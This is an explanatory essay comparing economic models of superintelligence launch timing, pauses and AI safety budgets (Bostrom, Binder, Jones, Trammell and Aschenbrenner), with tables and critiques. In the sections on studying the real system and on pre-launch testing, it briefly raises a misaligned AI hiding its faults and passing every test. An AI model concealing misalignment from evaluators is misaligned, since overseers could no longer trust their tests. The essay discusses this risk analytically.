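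The best wait depends heavily on the death rate before the launch, and Bostrom's value for it is doubtful. The model gives everyone a 1 in 40 (2.5%) chance of dying each year. But about 170,000 people die each day, which is about 62 million a year, or 0.8% of eight billion. Most people alive today will die decades from now, so fewer would die during a short delay than the model implies. The yearly share will rise as today's population ages. If it were 1% at the time of the launch, the best wait in the example would nearly double to about 18 years, with no change in the ethical assumptions, and the launch risk would have fallen to 8% by then.

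### Discounting, better lives and risk aversion

Bostrom next discounts later years of life by 3% a year. At that rate, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth about 33 years today, and one of 40 years is worth about 18. The break-even risk in the now-or-never choice drops from 97% to 44%. The 97% figure therefore depends heavily on people valuing a year of life in the year 3000 as much as next year.

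In the timing model, discounting adds the rate *ρ* to the denominator of the threshold, which becomes (*m*<sub>0</sub> − *m*<sub>1</sub>)/(*k* + *m*<sub>0</sub> + *ρ*). A higher *ρ* lowers the threshold, which means a longer wait.

Bostrom then supposes that life after the launch is twice as good as life now, which makes people more impatient. Finally, he adds risk aversion. Few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately, even though it wouldn't reduce their life expectancy. Bostrom uses a standard formula in which the value of a life rises more slowly than its length. With a parameter taken from health economics, doubling the discounted, quality-adjusted length of a life makes it only about 67% more valuable, so the coin flip is a bad bet.

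Starting from a launch risk of 50%, the best waits are:

| Model | Risk falls 1% a year | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | none | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| With a 3% discount rate | 29.1 years | 11.3 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| With life also twice as good after launch | none | 6.7 years | 3.2 years | 1.5 years |
| With risk aversion as well | 4.4 years | 8.4 years | 3.6 years | 1.6 years |

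When safety progress is fast, none of the changes to the model makes much difference. When it is slow, the answer can shift from launching now to waiting a generation, depending on preferences that economists can measure only roughly. Slow progress also leaves a large risk at launch. In the model with all the changes, people launch when the risk is 21% if it falls by 10% a year, and 48% if it falls by 1% a year.

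Even an extremely good future would not justify launching at once whatever the risk. If life after the launch were infinitely good, the best wait would still be about 3.6 years, assuming a 3% discount rate and a risk of catastrophe that starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year. This is because an avoidable catastrophe is a greater loss when the future it prevents is better. So even someone who cares only about benefits to people alive today has a reason to fund alignment research and give it some time.

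### If the aim is humanity's survival

For the transition goal, Bostrom cites a model by Binder (2021) that maximizes humanity's chance of survival instead of life expectancy. Before the launch, humanity faces a yearly background risk *h* of extinction from other causes, such as engineered pandemics or nuclear war. A successful launch permanently removes that risk, while a failed one causes human extinction.

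The chance of a good outcome from launching at time *t* is *e*<sup>−*ht*</sup>(1 − *P*). Per year, waiting adds *kP* to the chance of a successful launch but loses *h*(1 − *P*), because humanity might die out first. The best time to launch is when

*P* = *h* / (*k* + *h*).

This is almost the same formula as Bostrom's. If people became immortal after a successful launch, *m*<sub>1</sub> would be zero, and the only difference would be that Bostrom uses the death rate of individuals and Binder uses the extinction rate of humanity. The death rate is far higher, so the person-affecting view leads to a much earlier launch.

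Suppose that the background risk is 0.1% a year and the launch risk again starts at 50%. The author's arithmetic gives these results for the two models:

| Rate *k* | Best wait for people alive today | Launch risk then | Best wait for humanity's survival | Launch risk then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | none | 50% | about 170 years | 9% |
| 0.1 | 9.5 years | 19% | 39 years | 1% |
| 1 | 3 years | 2.4% | 6 years | 0.1% |

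Faster alignment progress helps both goals. As *k* rises from 0.01 to 1, life expectancy for people alive today increases from 700 years to about 1,270, and humanity's chance of a good outcome increases from 77% to 99%. The gap between the best launch times for the two goals also shrinks from 170 years to about three.

At moderate rates, though, pursuing either goal sets back the other. With *k* = 0.1, launching after 9.5 years would give humanity an 80% chance of a good outcome, compared with 95% after 39 years. But on Bostrom's mortality figure, more than 60% of the people alive today would die during the 39-year wait. Average life expectancy would be about 545 years, instead of 899 with the earlier launch.

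The background risk also matters. *How do AI timelines affect existential risk* argues that delay tends to lower total existential risk if the risk from AI is high relative to all the others, and to raise it otherwise. But Binder's formula suggests that, roughly, the yearly fall in launch risk must exceed the background risk for delay to help, however high the launch risk is. If the launch risk were stuck at 50%, waiting would only add other dangers to it. War could also make AI more dangerous during a delay, raising the launch risk.

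Binder concludes that publishing alignment research could lead a government to launch too early if it fears for its own survival. Such a government would put a higher number in place of *h*. If it expected a 1% yearly chance of destruction in a nuclear war, then with *k* = 0.1 it would launch once the risk fell to 9%, although waiting until 1% would be best for humanity. Publishing a safety technique that cut the risk from 12% to 5% could therefore prompt it to launch.

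This effect is possible but easy to overstate. If the government would have launched once the risk reached 9%, the technique makes the launch safer. Publishing it does harm only if something else, such as a more careful rival or a treaty, would otherwise have delayed the launch until the risk was lower still.

### Studying the real system

A constant rate of progress simplifies the formula but is unlikely in practice. Until someone can build superintelligence, alignment researchers have to study weaker systems and guess which methods will still work. Bostrom expects a "safety windfall" of faster progress once the system exists. Researchers could then run it under tight restrictions, look for failures and use its abilities to speed up their work. Progress would slow again as they ran out of easy problems.

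In Bostrom's scenarios, the launch risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 3.6 months after a launch becomes possible, and at 25% a year for the next year. For five years after that it falls by 5% or 10% a year, and then by 2% a year indefinitely. With the 5% figure, a starting risk of 50% drops to 35% after 3.6 months, 26% after 1.3 years and 20% after 6.3 years.

If the system is ready now, the best pause in this scenario is 3.6 months for a starting risk of 5%, 1.3 years for 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years for 80%. With a starting risk of 50%, launching after the 1.3-year pause still carries about a one-in-four chance of killing everybody.

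The windfall can also be a reason to hurry before the pause, a strategy Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one scenario, superintelligence is five years away and the launch risk falls by only 5% a year until then. If the decision-maker could skip those five years and start the pause immediately, doing so is the better choice in Bostrom's model, even though the launch would come five years earlier with a risk of 26% instead of 20%.

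For someone with the transition goal, those six points are a lot to accept in exchange for arriving five years sooner. They would rather have both the slower approach and the pause. The strategy is also risky if the pause might not happen. In the same scenario without a pause, the launch risk would be 50% after hurrying, compared with 39% after taking the five years.

Bostrom chose the rates of progress as illustrations, and nobody has measured them. The general point is plausible, and Amodei's comparison of early models to bacteria supports it. It is less clear that the first few months would be so productive, especially if the system were better at hiding its faults than researchers were at finding them.

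### Launching on the results of tests

Safety work can both make a system less dangerous and show how dangerous it is. A decision-maker who can learn from tests shouldn't fix a launch date in advance. Bostrom models this by supposing that nobody knows the launch risk when the system first becomes available, and that it is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%.

Each time safety work has cut the risk by another 20%, researchers run a test. The chance that the system fails the test equals its remaining risk, so a system with a 60% risk fails 60% of the time. After each result, the decision-maker updates the probabilities using Bayes' rule, then chooses whether to launch or keep working.

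At the rates above, the first test would come after about two months, when the average risk across the seven possibilities had fallen from 50% to 40%. A pass would lower the estimate to 24%, and a failure would raise it to 64%. The decision-maker can learn a lot from one test about whether the system is very dangerous, but not much about whether the risk is 10% or 20%, since systems at either level usually pass.

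If a launch is possible immediately and progress later slows to 5% a year, the average wait with testing is 1.4 years when the starting risk is really 1%, and 8.9 years when it is really 99%. Overall, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 to 5.1 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. If later progress is 10% a year instead, testing shortens the average wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years but raises the average risk from 15.4% to 16.9%. Testing is better for people alive today in both cases, but in the second it is worse for someone who cares only about the launch risk.

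The value of testing before launch depends largely on dangerous systems failing more often than safe ones. Häggström points to growing evidence that AI systems can be aware of their situation, and warns that a misaligned superintelligence might hide its misalignment. If it passed every test, the results would be falsely reassuring. Research on detecting this kind of deception would then be worth more than further tests of the same type. Bostrom adds the condition that whoever is in charge must be willing to delay the launch after a bad result.

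### Who gets to decide?

Häggström complains that Bostrom says nothing about consent. He concedes that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but thinks a solid majority of the world's population should have to agree before anyone launches superintelligence. In the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom replies that the paper's models are meant to help whoever makes the decision, just as someone can analyse the options for a patient who makes the final decision about surgery.

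That is a reasonable defence of the analysis, but the surgical comparison still has a problem. A patient who agrees to an operation risks only their own life, whereas a company that launched superintelligence would risk everyone's, and people who wanted to wait couldn't opt out.

People would disagree about the date even if they all accepted the model. With *k* = 0.1 and a starting risk of 50%, someone who expected to live ten more years would want to launch almost immediately, while someone who expected to live sixty would want to wait about 13 years. Bostrom says that old, sick and poor people should generally prefer an earlier launch. He argues that if policy gives extra weight to the worst off, that is a reason to go faster.

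One reply is that people who have reached about seventy have had a full life, so younger people should come first. Bostrom thinks this intuition comes from how hard old age is now and wouldn't apply if medicine restored people's health. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. Old people evidently value their time, but the study didn't test whether they would risk their grandchildren's lives for more of it.

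Häggström's other main objection is that most people want things that go beyond their own lifespan. He thinks the average person would reject even a 1% risk of an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000. This is a guess about public opinion, but it seems closer to the truth than 97%. Bostrom does discuss concern for relatives, but he expects its effects to roughly cancel out, because people who worry about their grandchildren may want a later launch and people who worry about their parents may want an earlier one.

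Nothing similar offsets concern for people who haven't been born yet. One commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* points out that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled humanity's future on a small chance of immortality. Another replies that most people care mainly about themselves, their families and their friends, as falling birth rates suggest. Both could be right, since someone can care much less about future people than about present ones and still care whether humanity goes extinct.

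Even a small amount of concern for humanity's survival justifies a much longer wait. In the example with *k* = 0.1, waiting 20 years instead of 9.5 would reduce life expectancy for people alive today by about a tenth, from 899 years to 807, but it would cut the launch risk from 19% to 7%. Someone who would give up a tenth of a very long life to make humanity's survival more likely should therefore wait about twice the time given by Bostrom's formula.

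Häggström suspects that Bostrom can answer any attack on his conclusion by saying "these are only calculations," while readers still conclude that AI should go faster. When a commenter made a similar prediction, Bostrom agreed that it was plausible. He also said that he wouldn't endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but that it might be part of a more complicated view and was worth studying separately. Studying one part of a view separately is normal in philosophy, but it would be misleading to quote the waiting times as advice without mentioning what they leave out.

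### Is a 97% risk acceptable?

According to a note in the paper, the launch risk can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. One commenter used this to test the 97% figure by imagining a launch that was certain to kill 97% of people and give the other 3% another 1,400 years. In the simplest model, this is equivalent to a launch with a 97% chance of killing everyone, yet almost anybody would find the certain killing monstrous. If future generations matter at all, the gamble with everyone's lives is even worse, because the 3% who survived the certain killing could rebuild.

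Bostrom answered that the model shows only when a launch would raise life expectancy, and that calling such a risk acceptable would be misleading. He also thought there might be a moral difference between killing a random part of the population and allowing technological progress to continue. The killing would also leave some people with 1,400 years to live and others with none, which matters to anyone who cares about equal outcomes.

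The first answer is correct about the 97%. But the commenter's objection doesn't depend on that number, and the more detailed models still lead to launches at risks of 20% or even 50%. A launch certain to kill one person in five would also horrify most people. If that comparison is fair, the life-expectancy models leave out something important about mass death, and modeling the timing in more detail won't fix that.

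### Other ways to save the dying

Yudkowsky and Soares, in *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, call "now or never" a false dichotomy. They think it would be a tragedy never to build superintelligence, but that rushing would kill everyone and so destroy the benefits too. For people dying now, they recommend ordinary medical research, AI built for narrow medical tasks, and preserving brains until someone can revive them. They add that nobody has asked sick people or their families whether they want to take the gamble.

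The first point applies to Bostrom's simplest model but not to the later ones, where waiting is always possible. Under similar assumptions, the later models support Yudkowsky and Soares's position. With a starting risk of 99% and progress of 1% a year, the best wait is 35.5 years, or 97 years with a 3% discount rate. Much of the disagreement is therefore about the launch risk and how fast research can lower it, rather than whether the benefits are worth having.

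Their other, stronger point is that better medicine without superintelligence would mean fewer people die during the wait. Bostrom accepts this but gives no probability for it. He doubts that brain preservation will help much, since hardly anyone has signed up for it, and progress against ageing has been slow. But both might improve with more money, and a government could fund them alongside alignment research while it waited.

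### How a pause can backfire

A delay of the right length can still do harm if people carry it out badly. Bostrom lists fourteen ways in which this could happen. Several would directly affect alignment research:

- A pause might come too early. If people decided that it had been pointless, they would be less willing to pause later, when researchers had better systems to study.
- Badly designed rules could take up researchers' time with paperwork that doesn't reduce the risk.
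- An exemption for national security could move AI development into military projects, where alignment work might be less competent.
- AI companies might unite against the campaign for a pause, play down the risks and cut the funding and influence of their own safety researchers.

Other items on the list concern what happens outside the laboratories. Development could move to less careful countries or continue in secret. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, so that AI would advance suddenly afterwards and give society less time to adapt. Enforcing the pause might require a powerful surveillance system. A pause meant to be short might never end, because there would always be a reason to wait longer.

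These dangers are plausible, but Bostrom doesn't say how likely they are, so the list can't show that pausing would do more harm than good. He also mentions that a failed campaign for a pause could increase funding for safety work, as a more acceptable alternative to pausing.

The formulas give the minimum rate of alignment progress at which a pause is still worthwhile. At a launch risk of 50%, waiting helps people alive today only if the risk falls by at least about 2.4% a year. In Binder's model, with a background risk of 0.1%, a fall of 0.1% a year is enough. If a clumsy pause cut alignment progress from 4% to 2% a year, someone with a person-affecting view should oppose it, but someone who wanted only to maximize humanity's chances should still support it.

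Bostrom most favours a pause in which the leading developer uses its lead to take extra precautions. Such a pause needs no new regulator and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he says current leads are only a few months. At the rates he assumes, the first 3.6 months of work on the real system would remove about 30% of the launch risk, which is valuable but leaves most of the risk in place.

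A government moratorium could last longer, but it would carry a greater risk of militarisation and of staying in place after it had stopped being useful. A worldwide ban would leave fewer places for development to continue, but for the same reason it could become permanent. Bostrom suggests a more limited pause for a close race between the United States and China. Both could suspend large training runs for a fixed period, and inspectors could check that their biggest AI centres were idle. If the pause began once dangerous systems were within reach and left researchers enough computing power to study them, it would cover the months in which he expects alignment research to progress fastest.

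## How much extinction risk faster growth is worth

In Bostrom's models, people accept a risk of extinction mainly in exchange for longer lives. The near-term goal also includes higher income, and the Stanford economist Charles Jones has tried to estimate how much extinction risk that could justify. In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), he supposes that AI raises economic growth to 10% a year, about five times the US average over the past 150 years, but that each year of using it carries a fixed probability of killing everyone. A planner then chooses how many years to run the AI before shutting it off permanently, with the aim of maximizing total wellbeing.

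### When to switch the AI off

Let *g* be the growth rate with AI, *δ* the yearly risk of extinction and *T* the number of years that the AI runs. Humanity survives with probability *e*<sup>−*δT*</sup>, and consumption per person rises from *c*<sub>0</sub> to *c*<sub>0</sub>*e*<sup>*gT*</sup>. To keep the model simple, Jones makes all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, after which consumption stays constant forever. The planner chooses *T* to maximize

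*e*<sup>−*δT*</sup> × *N* × *u*(*c*<sub>0</sub>*e*<sup>*gT*</sup>) / *ρ*,

where *N* is the population, *ρ* is the discount rate, and *u*(*c*) is the wellbeing from a year of life at consumption *c*, with death counting as zero. *N* and *ρ* scale every option equally, so they don't affect the best *T*.

Another year of AI raises consumption by the fraction *g*, but with probability *δ* everyone loses their life. Let *v*(*c*) be the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. The gain and the loss are equal when

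*v*(*c*) = *g* / *δ*,

and that is when the planner should stop.

In the 2023 working paper, Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and estimates consumption per person at about $40,000, so the ratio *v* is roughly 6 today. At 10% growth, AI is therefore worth starting only if the yearly risk is below 10%/6, or about 1.7%. The planner never switches the AI on if the risk is 2%, but runs it until *v* reaches 10 if the risk is 1%.

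How long that takes depends on how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. Economists describe this with a number, *γ*. When *γ* is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. When *γ* is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and when it is 3, a quarter as much. With a yearly risk of 1%, Jones gets these results:

| *γ* | Years of AI | Consumption afterwards | Total risk of extinction |
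|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% |

So a planner with *γ* = 1 would accept a one-in-three chance of human extinction to make people 55 times richer if they survive, while one with *γ* = 2 would accept the risk for less than five years. With *γ* = 1, people have to become enormously richer before they value their lives much more relative to another increase in income. With *γ* = 2, *v* is 7*c* − 1 (setting today's consumption to 1), so a 57% rise in consumption raises *v* from 6 to 10.

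Jones chose the 1% and 2% figures as illustrations and regards a *γ* of 2 or more as more reasonable than 1. A value of 1.5, which some economists use as a central estimate, gives about eight years of AI and a total extinction risk of 8%.

The acceptable extinction risk also differs between rich and poor people. With *γ* = 2, someone living on half of average US consumption would value a year of life at only 2.5 years of their own consumption, and would start the AI at any yearly risk below 4%.

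### Infinite wealth and longer lives

Jones's second model is closer to a launch decision. Society either adopts AI permanently or never does, and adopting it carries a single, immediate risk of extinction. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. With AI, growth is either 10% or so fast that consumption immediately becomes infinite. Jones also considers the possibility that AI halves the death rate, which would double life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The highest acceptable risks are:

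| *γ* | 10% growth | 10% growth, half the deaths | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, half the deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

When *γ* is 2, even infinite wealth adds little to wellbeing. A year of life today is worth 6 units on Jones's scale, and no amount of consumption can raise it above 7. That gain of one sixth would justify an extinction risk of at most one in seven. Ordinary growth would eventually provide much of the same gain, so the acceptable risk is half of one in seven, or 7.1%.

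This limit doesn't apply to longer lives, because an extra year is worth about as much as the years people already have. Jones says lower mortality and extinction risk are "in the same units". The planner discounts the future by 1% a year, on top of a 1% annual death rate. Halving deaths reduces the combined rate from 2% to 1.5%, which makes the future worth a third more and justifies a 25% extinction risk even if AI adds no wealth. At the death rate of about 0.07% that Bostrom assumed after a successful launch, the acceptable risk at *γ* = 2 would be roughly 50%.

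Caring more about the future can raise or lower the acceptable extinction risk. When Jones lowers the discount rate, the acceptable risk for infinite consumption at *γ* = 2 falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, because extinction destroys more value. But if AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%. Births stay the same in the model and fewer people die, so the population grows faster forever, and the future with AI becomes about eleven times as valuable as the future without it. In a simpler example without permanent population growth, doubling everyone's lifespan justifies a risk of up to 50%.

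Like Bostrom's simplest model, this one compares developing AI now with never developing it. Jones says it leaves out safety investment, and that delaying until the risk can't go any lower may be best. The 91% figure therefore applies only to risk that alignment research could never remove.

### Growth without AI, and a pause

Tom Houlden (2024) extended Jones's first model in a forum post on *The AI Dilemma*. Jones's planner gets no growth after switching the AI off, which overstates the benefit of running it. Houlden instead allows consumption to grow by 2% a year without AI and spreads the risk over time. With *γ* close to 1, 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk, the best period for running AI falls from 37 years to 15, and the total risk the planner accepts falls from about 31% to 14%.

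With *γ* = 2 and the same growth and risk, the planner no longer runs the AI at all unless the discount rate is above 7%. The effect is smaller if AI raises growth to 30%, because 2% growth is then a poor substitute.

Houlden also considers a six-month pause for safety work that cuts the yearly risk from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9%, assuming AI growth of 30%. In the best case, the pause makes the future 3.27% more valuable. In Houlden's results, the pause helps only if extra consumption loses value slowly and either the discount rate is low or the risk falls by the larger amount. Otherwise, the delay loses more value than the added safety provides.

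The negative results are doubtful. With *γ* = 2, a 2% discount rate and the larger cut in risk, the model as Houlden describes it gives a gain of about 0.2%. In August 2025, Houlden reported a coding error in a related calculation of the best length for a pause. With the error fixed, more pauses were worth taking. The growth extension is therefore the stronger reason to doubt Jones's higher figures. A pause also weakens the case for accepting high risk, but only if researchers use it to make AI safer.

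### When standing still is dangerous

Jones's first model treats people as perfectly safe once the AI is off, although nuclear weapons and engineered pandemics could still kill them. Economist Philip Trammell and former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025) that faster technological growth can therefore make humanity safer. In the latest version, from the turn of 2026, they conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and may easily be high. Below that rate, faster growth increases both consumption and the chance of survival.

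The version of December 2024 sets out the argument in detail. Trammell and Aschenbrenner begin with "state risk", the danger from having a given level of technology. Let *A* be the level of technology, *δ*(*A*) the yearly risk at that level and *Ȧ* the speed at which technology advances. Cumulative risk is

*X* = ∫ *δ*(*A*) / *Ȧ* d*A*,

and the probability of surviving forever is *e*<sup>−*X*</sup>. If humanity needs 50 years to cross a range of technology that carries a 0.1% yearly risk, it adds 5% to *X*. Crossing the same range in 25 years adds half as much. Stopping there would be fatal in the end, since even a 0.1% yearly risk leaves only a 37% chance of surviving a thousand years.

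Acceleration helps here only if the risk eventually falls fast enough for *X* to be finite. If *X* is infinite, a catastrophe is certain at any steady speed, unless a permanent acceleration is large enough to make *X* finite. Thorstad objected that defenders of the time of perils hypothesis had given little reason to expect such a fall, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner try to provide a reason.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that richer people will pay more for safety. As people consume more, an extra dollar of consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose from extinction. A planner might accept dangerous technologies at first, then spend more and more on safety until the risk falls towards zero. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an existential risk Kuznets curve, after the theory that pollution rises and then falls as countries grow richer. A planner who expects faster growth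 may also be more careful now, because the future is worth more.

The curve appears only if *γ* is above 1. Otherwise, people keep valuing extra consumption too highly to make themselves safe. A high *γ* therefore makes Jones's planner cautious about AI but gives Trammell and Aschenbrenner's planner a reason to welcome general growth. The curve also requires safety spending to be effective enough that society could lower the risk by holding consumption constant and putting all its additional resources into safety.

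In their simulation, the yearly extinction risk is 0.1% today and starts to fall in about 25 years, and humanity has a 65% chance of surviving. Jumping ten years ahead in technology would raise that chance by only about 0.7 percentage points. If AI delivered the jump but carried a one-off extinction risk of more than about 1.1%, humanity's odds of survival would fall. Two years of Jones's 10% growth would advance technology by about the same amount, but with a 2% extinction risk. The trade would look better if the existing risks were much higher than 0.1% a year.

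### Risk from building AI

The main danger in Jones's models, and in a launch of superintelligence, comes from the step to a new system rather than from state risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this danger "transition risk". In a January 2025 presentation of the paper, their example was building an AI with unknown but immediate effects.

Suppose that the yearly risk is proportional to *Ȧ*<sup>*ζ*</sup>, so *ζ* measures how strongly it responds to the speed of development:

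- If *ζ* = 1, doubling the speed doubles the yearly risk but halves the time, and total risk stays the same. Jones assumed this in *Life and Growth* (2016), where each new technology is like a round of Russian roulette.
- If *ζ* = 2, doubling the speed makes the yearly risk four times as high and doubles the total.
- If *ζ* is below 1, going faster lowers the total.

Nobody has measured *ζ* for AI, but it is probably above 1 if alignment researchers need a certain number of months to study each system before developers build the next. It could be closer to 1 if researchers can learn little until the next system exists.

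Good policy changes the threshold for *ζ*. In the 2024 model, once society has begun to give up consumption for safety, a brief acceleration still lowers total risk as long as *ζ* is below 1 + *β*/(*γ* − 1), where *β* measures how strongly risk responds to those sacrifices. The simulation uses *γ* = 1.5 and *β* = 2, so the threshold is 5.

But the higher threshold depends on one safety measure protecting against many experiments at once. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say this assumption is reasonable for monitoring wastewater to catch pandemics early, but not for safety equipment that every laboratory needs. Alignment research includes both kinds of work. A training method that makes every model more honest can protect against several projects at once, but each new model still needs its own tests. Faster development would leave less time for those tests.

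In another example, which may be closer to AI, safety improves on its own schedule while dangerous technology speeds up. Acceleration can then reduce the chance of long-term survival from positive to zero. The result that faster growth is safer applies when everything that affects the risk speeds up together. Faster capability research would meet that condition only if alignment research and government oversight also sped up.

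Slowing AI development adds risk of its own if dangerous AI is already in use. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, points out that when AI companies slow down, they add months of risk from existing models without reducing the risk of each advance. A slowdown therefore has to produce enough safety knowledge to offset that added risk.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that the effect of speed on transition risk is ambiguous. In the latest version of their paper, as quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), they say that faster growth increases transition risk if risk rises more than proportionally with the rate of experiments. The safest growth rate may then be finite, but it remains positive as long as there is any state risk. This conclusion is about technology as a whole, so society could follow it by speeding up vaccines and clean energy while slowing the most capable AI.

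The 2024 paper doesn't support the much stronger conclusions that some readers have drawn about AI. The business newsletter 2PM infers that pausing merely lengthens exposure to danger, and the newsletter Faster, please! suggests in *AI acceleration* that slowing AI may be the biggest risk of all. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say they are not arguing against regulating risky technologies, since growth lowers risk in their model partly by bringing strict regulation sooner.

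The assumption of good policy is also doubtful while companies and countries are racing. One commenter on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a 2019 draft of the research, objected that fear of falling behind a rival can push a society to develop dangerous technology, however rich it becomes. In *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races*, Currie (2026) finds that competitors stop racing once they are rich enough, but may invest too little in safety before then.

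### Alignment research when growth is the aim

In Jones's first model, alignment research would enter as a lower yearly risk. With *γ* = 2 and 10% growth, the results are:

| Yearly risk | Years of AI | Consumption afterwards | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0 | 1 times today's | 0% |
| 1% | 4.5 | 1.6 times | 4.4% |
| 0.5% | 11 | 3 times | 5.3% |
| 0.1% | 27 | 14 times | 2.6% |

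For a planner who wants growth, alignment research makes most of that growth worth the risk. Cutting the yearly risk from 1% to 0.1% allows people to become 14 times richer instead of 1.6 times. But a lower yearly risk doesn't always improve the odds of a good transition. Halving it from 1% to 0.5% slightly raises the total risk, because the planner responds by running the AI for more than twice as long. In reality, companies are unlikely to switch off profitable AI at a yearly risk of 2%, so better alignment would probably reduce the total risk more than the table shows.

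Work on growth and work on safety also compete for the same people. *Life and Growth* recommends moving some inventors from raising consumption to saving lives as society gets richer. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), this makes growth less valuable than safety but not bad in itself. For AI, the recommendation would mean moving researchers from capability to alignment even if growth slowed a little. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) uses a growth model and similarly finds that even a low probability of catastrophe justifies substantial investment in alignment. Jones later estimated how large a safety budget should be.

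Growth plays a more positive role in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, because richer societies can afford more alignment research and have more reason to pay for it. But the money has to reach researchers before dangerous systems arrive. If AI makes society rich in the same few years that it becomes dangerous, governments may not have time to use that wealth to make AI safer.

They advise supporting measures against existential risk that are well targeted and slow broad technological progress only a little. Alignment research fits that description better than a slowdown of the whole economy. A pause on the most capable AI is harder to classify because it targets one technology but could greatly reduce growth if that technology would otherwise provide most of it.

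## How much to spend on lowering the risk

In his growth models, Jones asks how much danger people should accept in return for higher income. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), he instead assumes that companies will build advanced AI anyway, and asks what share of output people should spend on making it less dangerous. In this model, the danger comes only once, about ten years from now, when AI either kills everyone or doesn't. Money spent before then lowers the chance that it does.

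### The spending condition

Let *y* be a person's income, *x* the part that goes to safety, and *c* = *y* − *x* the part left for consumption. The risk of extinction is *δ*(*x*), which falls as *x* rises. *V* is the wellbeing that the person can expect from the rest of their life if there is no catastrophe, and *β* discounts it because it comes later. The person chooses *x* to maximize

*u*(*c*) + (1 − *δ*(*x*)) × *βV*.

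An extra dollar for safety costs *u*′(*c*), the wellbeing that the dollar would have bought today. In return, it slightly raises the chance of living to enjoy *V*. The best budget is the one at which the cost and the gain are equal:

*u*′(*c*) = −*δ*′(*x*) × *βV*.

Multiplying both sides by *x* and dividing by *cu*′(*c*) gives Jones's condition,

*s* / (1 − *s*) = *η* × *δ* × *L*,

where *s* is the share of income that goes to safety. The effectiveness of spending, *η*, is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. *L* is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption.

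Jones first tries deliberately low numbers. US agencies value a life at about $10 million when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. Consumption per person was about $56,000 in 2023, so *L* is about 180. For the risk he takes 1% over the next two decades, although the median AI researcher in a large survey gave 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. For effectiveness he takes 0.01, which is very pessimistic. At that value, doubling the safety budget would cut a 1% risk only to about 0.993%. The result is

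0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%,

so Jones concludes that it could be right to spend at least 1.8% of GDP on safety.

This calculation counts only the value people alive today place on their own lives and gives no weight to future generations. Someone who values their life at $10 million should pay up to $100,000 to avoid a 1% chance of death, which is more than a year's GDP per person.

### Jones's results

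The full model needs a curve that shows how the risk falls as spending rises. In the baseline, the risk starts at 1%, and no amount of money can remove more than half of it. Spending an entire year's GDP would lower it from 1% to 0.75%, according to Jones's slides from August 2025. Even with such poor returns, the best budget in the model is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which leaves a risk of 0.67%.

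The best budget is 8.3% of GDP if the starting risk is only 0.5%, and 5.9% if money can remove only a fifth of the risk. More effective spending can also lower the best budget. It would fall to 12.5% if spending a year's GDP removed 80% of the removable risk instead of 50%, because less money would buy most of the available safety.

Since nobody knows the right inputs, Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen values. The starting risk varied from 0% to 2%, and the share of it that spending could remove varied from none to all. The best budget averaged 8.1% of GDP, and about 65% of the simulations justified spending at least 1%.

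In another 33%, the best amount was zero because even the first dollar would reduce the risk too little to be worth spending. This can happen when the risk is tiny or when money does little to reduce it. Starting from the baseline, the best amount would fall to zero if the risk were 0.1%, or if spending were five times less effective. So Jones doesn't claim that every existential risk deserves a large budget, however small or hard to reduce it is.

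### Ten years of costs

By a simple check, the baseline spending costs more than its benefit is worth. Spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years adds up to about 1.6 years of GDP, or $134,000 per person at Jones's figure of $85,000 a year. It lowers each person's risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million per life. Jones's introduction also suggests that eliminating a 1% risk would justify spending 5–10% of income a year, so 15.8% is too much for removing a third of that risk.

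The cause seems to be a mismatch of units. The model measures income in ten-year periods, so a life worth 180 years of consumption is worth only 18 periods. But the calculation still uses the value of life in years, which in effect means it includes the benefit of ten years of safety work but the cost of only one.

Charging for all ten years, with everything else unchanged, gives very different answers:

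| Case | Best share of GDP in Jones's model | Best share with ten years of costs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% risk | 8.3% | 0% |
| 1% risk (baseline) | 15.8% | 0% |
| 2% risk | 23.2% | 0% |
| 1% risk, only a fifth of it removable | 5.9% | 0% |
| 1% risk, counting one future generation | 29.5% | about 5% |

Most of the simulations would probably give zero too. But the corrected answer rises quickly with the risk, so safety spending isn't necessarily a waste. Some spending is worthwhile once the starting risk is above about 2.4%. At 5%, the median answer to one version of the survey question, the best share is about 8% of GDP, and at 10% it is the original 15.8%.

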